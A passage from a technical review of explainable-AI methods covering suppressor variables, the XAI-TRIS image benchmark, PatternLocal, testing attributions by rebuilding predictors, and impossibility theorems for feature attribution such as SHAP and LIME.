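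In simulations on linear data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, failed to identify suppressor variables as unimportant, as did LIME and SHAP.

Whether any of this is an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the data or the model. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, so a suppressor should get zero. But the two-sensor model uses $x_2$, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 84% without it. An explanation that gives $x_2$ zero correctly reflects its lack of association with the label but leaves out part of how the model works.

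These results therefore show that a high attribution is poor evidence of a link between a feature and the outcome, not that LIME or SHAP is unfaithful to the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that, as a result, an explanation may include changing a suppressor as a way to get a different prediction, although the change would not affect the real-world outcome. For example, adjusting the noise probe would change the epilepsy model's output without helping the patient.

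### XAI-TRIS: suppressors in non-linear problems

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, took the same definition of importance to images of 64 by 64 pixels. The images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, and there are four tasks:

- Linear: one class has a T shape near the top left, and the other has an L shape near the bottom right.
- Multiplicative: the shapes are in the same places but scale the background instead of adding to it.
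- Moved and rotated: a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether both have the same sign.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise, so pixels just outside a shape become suppressors for those inside it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images per dataset, trained up to three kinds of classifier on each, and compared 16 explanation methods. The classifiers averaged between 86% and 100% accuracy, and at least 99.9% on the XOR task.

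One score was the share of an explanation's total attribution that fell on the shapes. In the XOR task, the two shapes cover about 512 of the 4,096 pixels before blurring, so an explanation that spread its attribution evenly would score about 12.5%.

No explanation method was best in every setting, and smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most of them. LIME often produced maps that made no sense, regardless of the classifier. On the XOR and moved-and-rotated tasks with smoothed backgrounds, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, which highlights edges and does not use the classifier.

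That result is serious for anyone who uses these maps to locate a tumour or a defect, but it is weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the classifier. A Laplace filter gives the same map for a perfect classifier and a broken one, so it can't be faithful to either. Its high score shows that a map can do well on the benchmark by finding the shape, even if it doesn't describe the classifier. Clark and colleagues also caution that the shapes stood out unusually clearly in the moved-and-rotated task.

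Gjølbye and colleagues tried to remove suppressors from local explanations. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear surrogate with weights $w$, as LIME does. It then takes real training records near the input, computes the surrogate's output $\tilde y=w\cdot x$ for each, and gives feature $j$ the score

$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

For the two-sensor model this gives 1 and 0, provided the neighbourhood is wide enough to cover the data. Gjølbye and colleagues also give a non-linear example with $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The model is $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. At $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, its slopes are 1, 2 and 1, so a linear surrogate gives $x_3$, which is pure noise, as much weight as $x_1$. PatternLocal gives $x_3$ zero, because the covariance of $x_3$ with the surrogate's output is proportional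 to $w_1-w_2+w_3=1-2+1=0$, where the $w_i$ are the surrogate's weights.

But the derivation assumes that covariances are the same in the neighbourhood as in the whole dataset, and weighting the records by a Gaussian kernel changes them. For the model $x_1-x_2$, with normally distributed signal and noise of standard deviation 1 and a kernel of standard deviation $h$, the two scores are in the ratio $1+1/h^2$ to $-1/h^2$, which is 2 to −1 at $h=1$ and 101 to −100 at $h=0.1$. In a narrow neighbourhood, PatternLocal therefore returns scores in nearly the same ratio as the surrogate's original weights.

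In Gjølbye and colleagues' experiments, it still beat every other method on the XOR and moved-and-rotated tasks, except that edge filters matched or beat it on moved-and-rotated shapes with smoothed backgrounds. They tuned each method's settings on a separate set of images to bring its maps close to the known answers. That makes the comparison fairer, but an analyst with real data has no known answers to tune on.

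### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed testing explanations, including those from SHAP and LIME, by using them to predict the model's output, without deleting anything. This should be possible if the explanations describe how the model uses its features.

1. Compute attributions for a sample of training records.
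2. For each feature, sort these records into 20 bins by the feature's value, average the attributions in each bin, and join the averages into a curve.
3. For a new record, look up its value on each feature's curve and add the results to a constant.
4. Compare the totals with the model's outputs on held-out records, using R².

Only the constant in the sum adapts to the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer chose this simple construction because a flexible learner could make up for what the explanation lacks, and the explanation would then score well.

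They also tested two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when one feature is set to a given value and the others keep their values from the data. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in output among records with similar values of the feature. The scores are averages over 13 real datasets and four types of model.

| Explanation | R², curves simply added | R², one coefficient fitted per curve | R², curves shuffled and added |
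|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

Shuffling each curve's values ruins the scores, so the scores depend on what the explanations contain. Much of LIME's deficit comes from scale, because its ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients.

Selbæk and Hammer proved that, when features are independent, adding partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. SHAP did worse than partial dependence on all five artificial designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It did better on 12 of 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. The theory supports their view that dependence between features explains the reversal, but the real datasets also differ from the artificial ones in other ways.

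SHAP's lead on dependent data isn't evidence for conditional replacement. When Selbæk and Hammer compared marginal SHAP for tree models with a version meant to approximate conditional replacement, the scores differed by only 0.0004.

An additive explanation can't convey interactions. In the artificial design with the most interaction, the best additive summary could reproduce only about a quarter of the variation in the signal. For the sickness score, with all four combinations of symptoms equally common, the limit is 11%. A low test score can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the model isn't additive. The test can't measure how much of the rest a tree, a rule or a list of interactions captures.

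It also averages away much of the local detail in an explanation. In Oh's insurance example, the effect of smoking depended on body-mass index, but a single smoking curve gives all smokers the same effect, even if their individual attributions differ.

A small change to the construction can make such a test useless. If the test predicts a new record from the attribution totals of nearby records, it only averages the model's outputs for those neighbours, because SHAP attributions always add up to the model's output minus a constant. Selbæk and Hammer point out that made-up attributions with the same totals would get the same score.

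They then tested the quality measures by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each measure ranked the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation, which deletes random groups of features and compares the changes in output with the groups' attributions, did so in 98.0% of cases, and their own test did so in 96.7%. Infidelity did fairly well when the damage was added noise, but it ranked the intact explanation above a shuffled one in only 34.7% of cases. Two measures of attribution concentration ranked the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time.

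This result supports deletion-based measures, but detecting heavy damage is a minimum requirement. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, also gave the intact version the better score in 95.8% of cases, even though an explanation that gave every input the same scores would be perfect by that measure. A measure that passes the damage test may still fail to identify the more faithful of two sensible methods.

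### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Better tests can't help if the attribution doesn't contain the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their main theorem has four premises:

- The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average over a baseline distribution (completeness).
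- If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model (linearity).
- The feature takes continuous values, and some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine a given behaviour near the input with many piecewise linear shapes further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

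Under these premises, no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Guessing "rising" with a fixed probability gives accuracies on rising and falling models that add up to 1, and no such rule can guarantee a higher sum for all the models in question.

Two models with one feature show why. Suppose the input is 0, and half the baseline records have the value −5 and half have 5. Near 0, model A outputs $x$ and model B outputs $-x$. Further out, both bend to output −1 at −5 and at 5. Both models output 0 at the input and average −1 over the baseline, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's.

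An attribution of zero also doesn't generally mean that a feature has no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular SHAP value is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over a range of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. Linear models are an exception, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is more than the theorem proves.

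The theorem covers SHAP with marginal replacement. Conditional Shapley values violate linearity when features are dependent, since they can give credit to $x_2$ in the model $f=x_1$. But the example with models A and B relies only on completeness, so conditional replacement fails there too. Interaction scores that must add up to the same difference in output also fail, because with a single feature there are no interactions to score.

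A spline fitted close to 0 would distinguish A from B, and so would LIME's straight line if fitted in a narrow neighbourhood. For questions about small changes, the theorem therefore supports local surrogates in general, not just non-linear ones.

The distance over which a slope is reliable depends on how quickly the slope can change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, its output and gradient at one input place no restriction on how it classifies any finite set of other inputs. The output and gradient are informative if the gradient is bounded and changes smoothly. For example, if the slope in some direction is 3 and can't change by more than 2 per unit, any step shorter than 3 units in that direction will raise the output. Black-box queries alone can't establish such a limit, because the slope may change sharply between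 the points tested.

According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups of features can succeed. This supports deleting correlated features together when testing whether an explanation is faithful.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. To find out whether a higher credit score would change a loan decision, an analyst can raise the score in steps and watch the output. This doesn't require an attribution or a surrogate, but the analyst still has to decide whether the applicant's debts and payment history should change along with the score.
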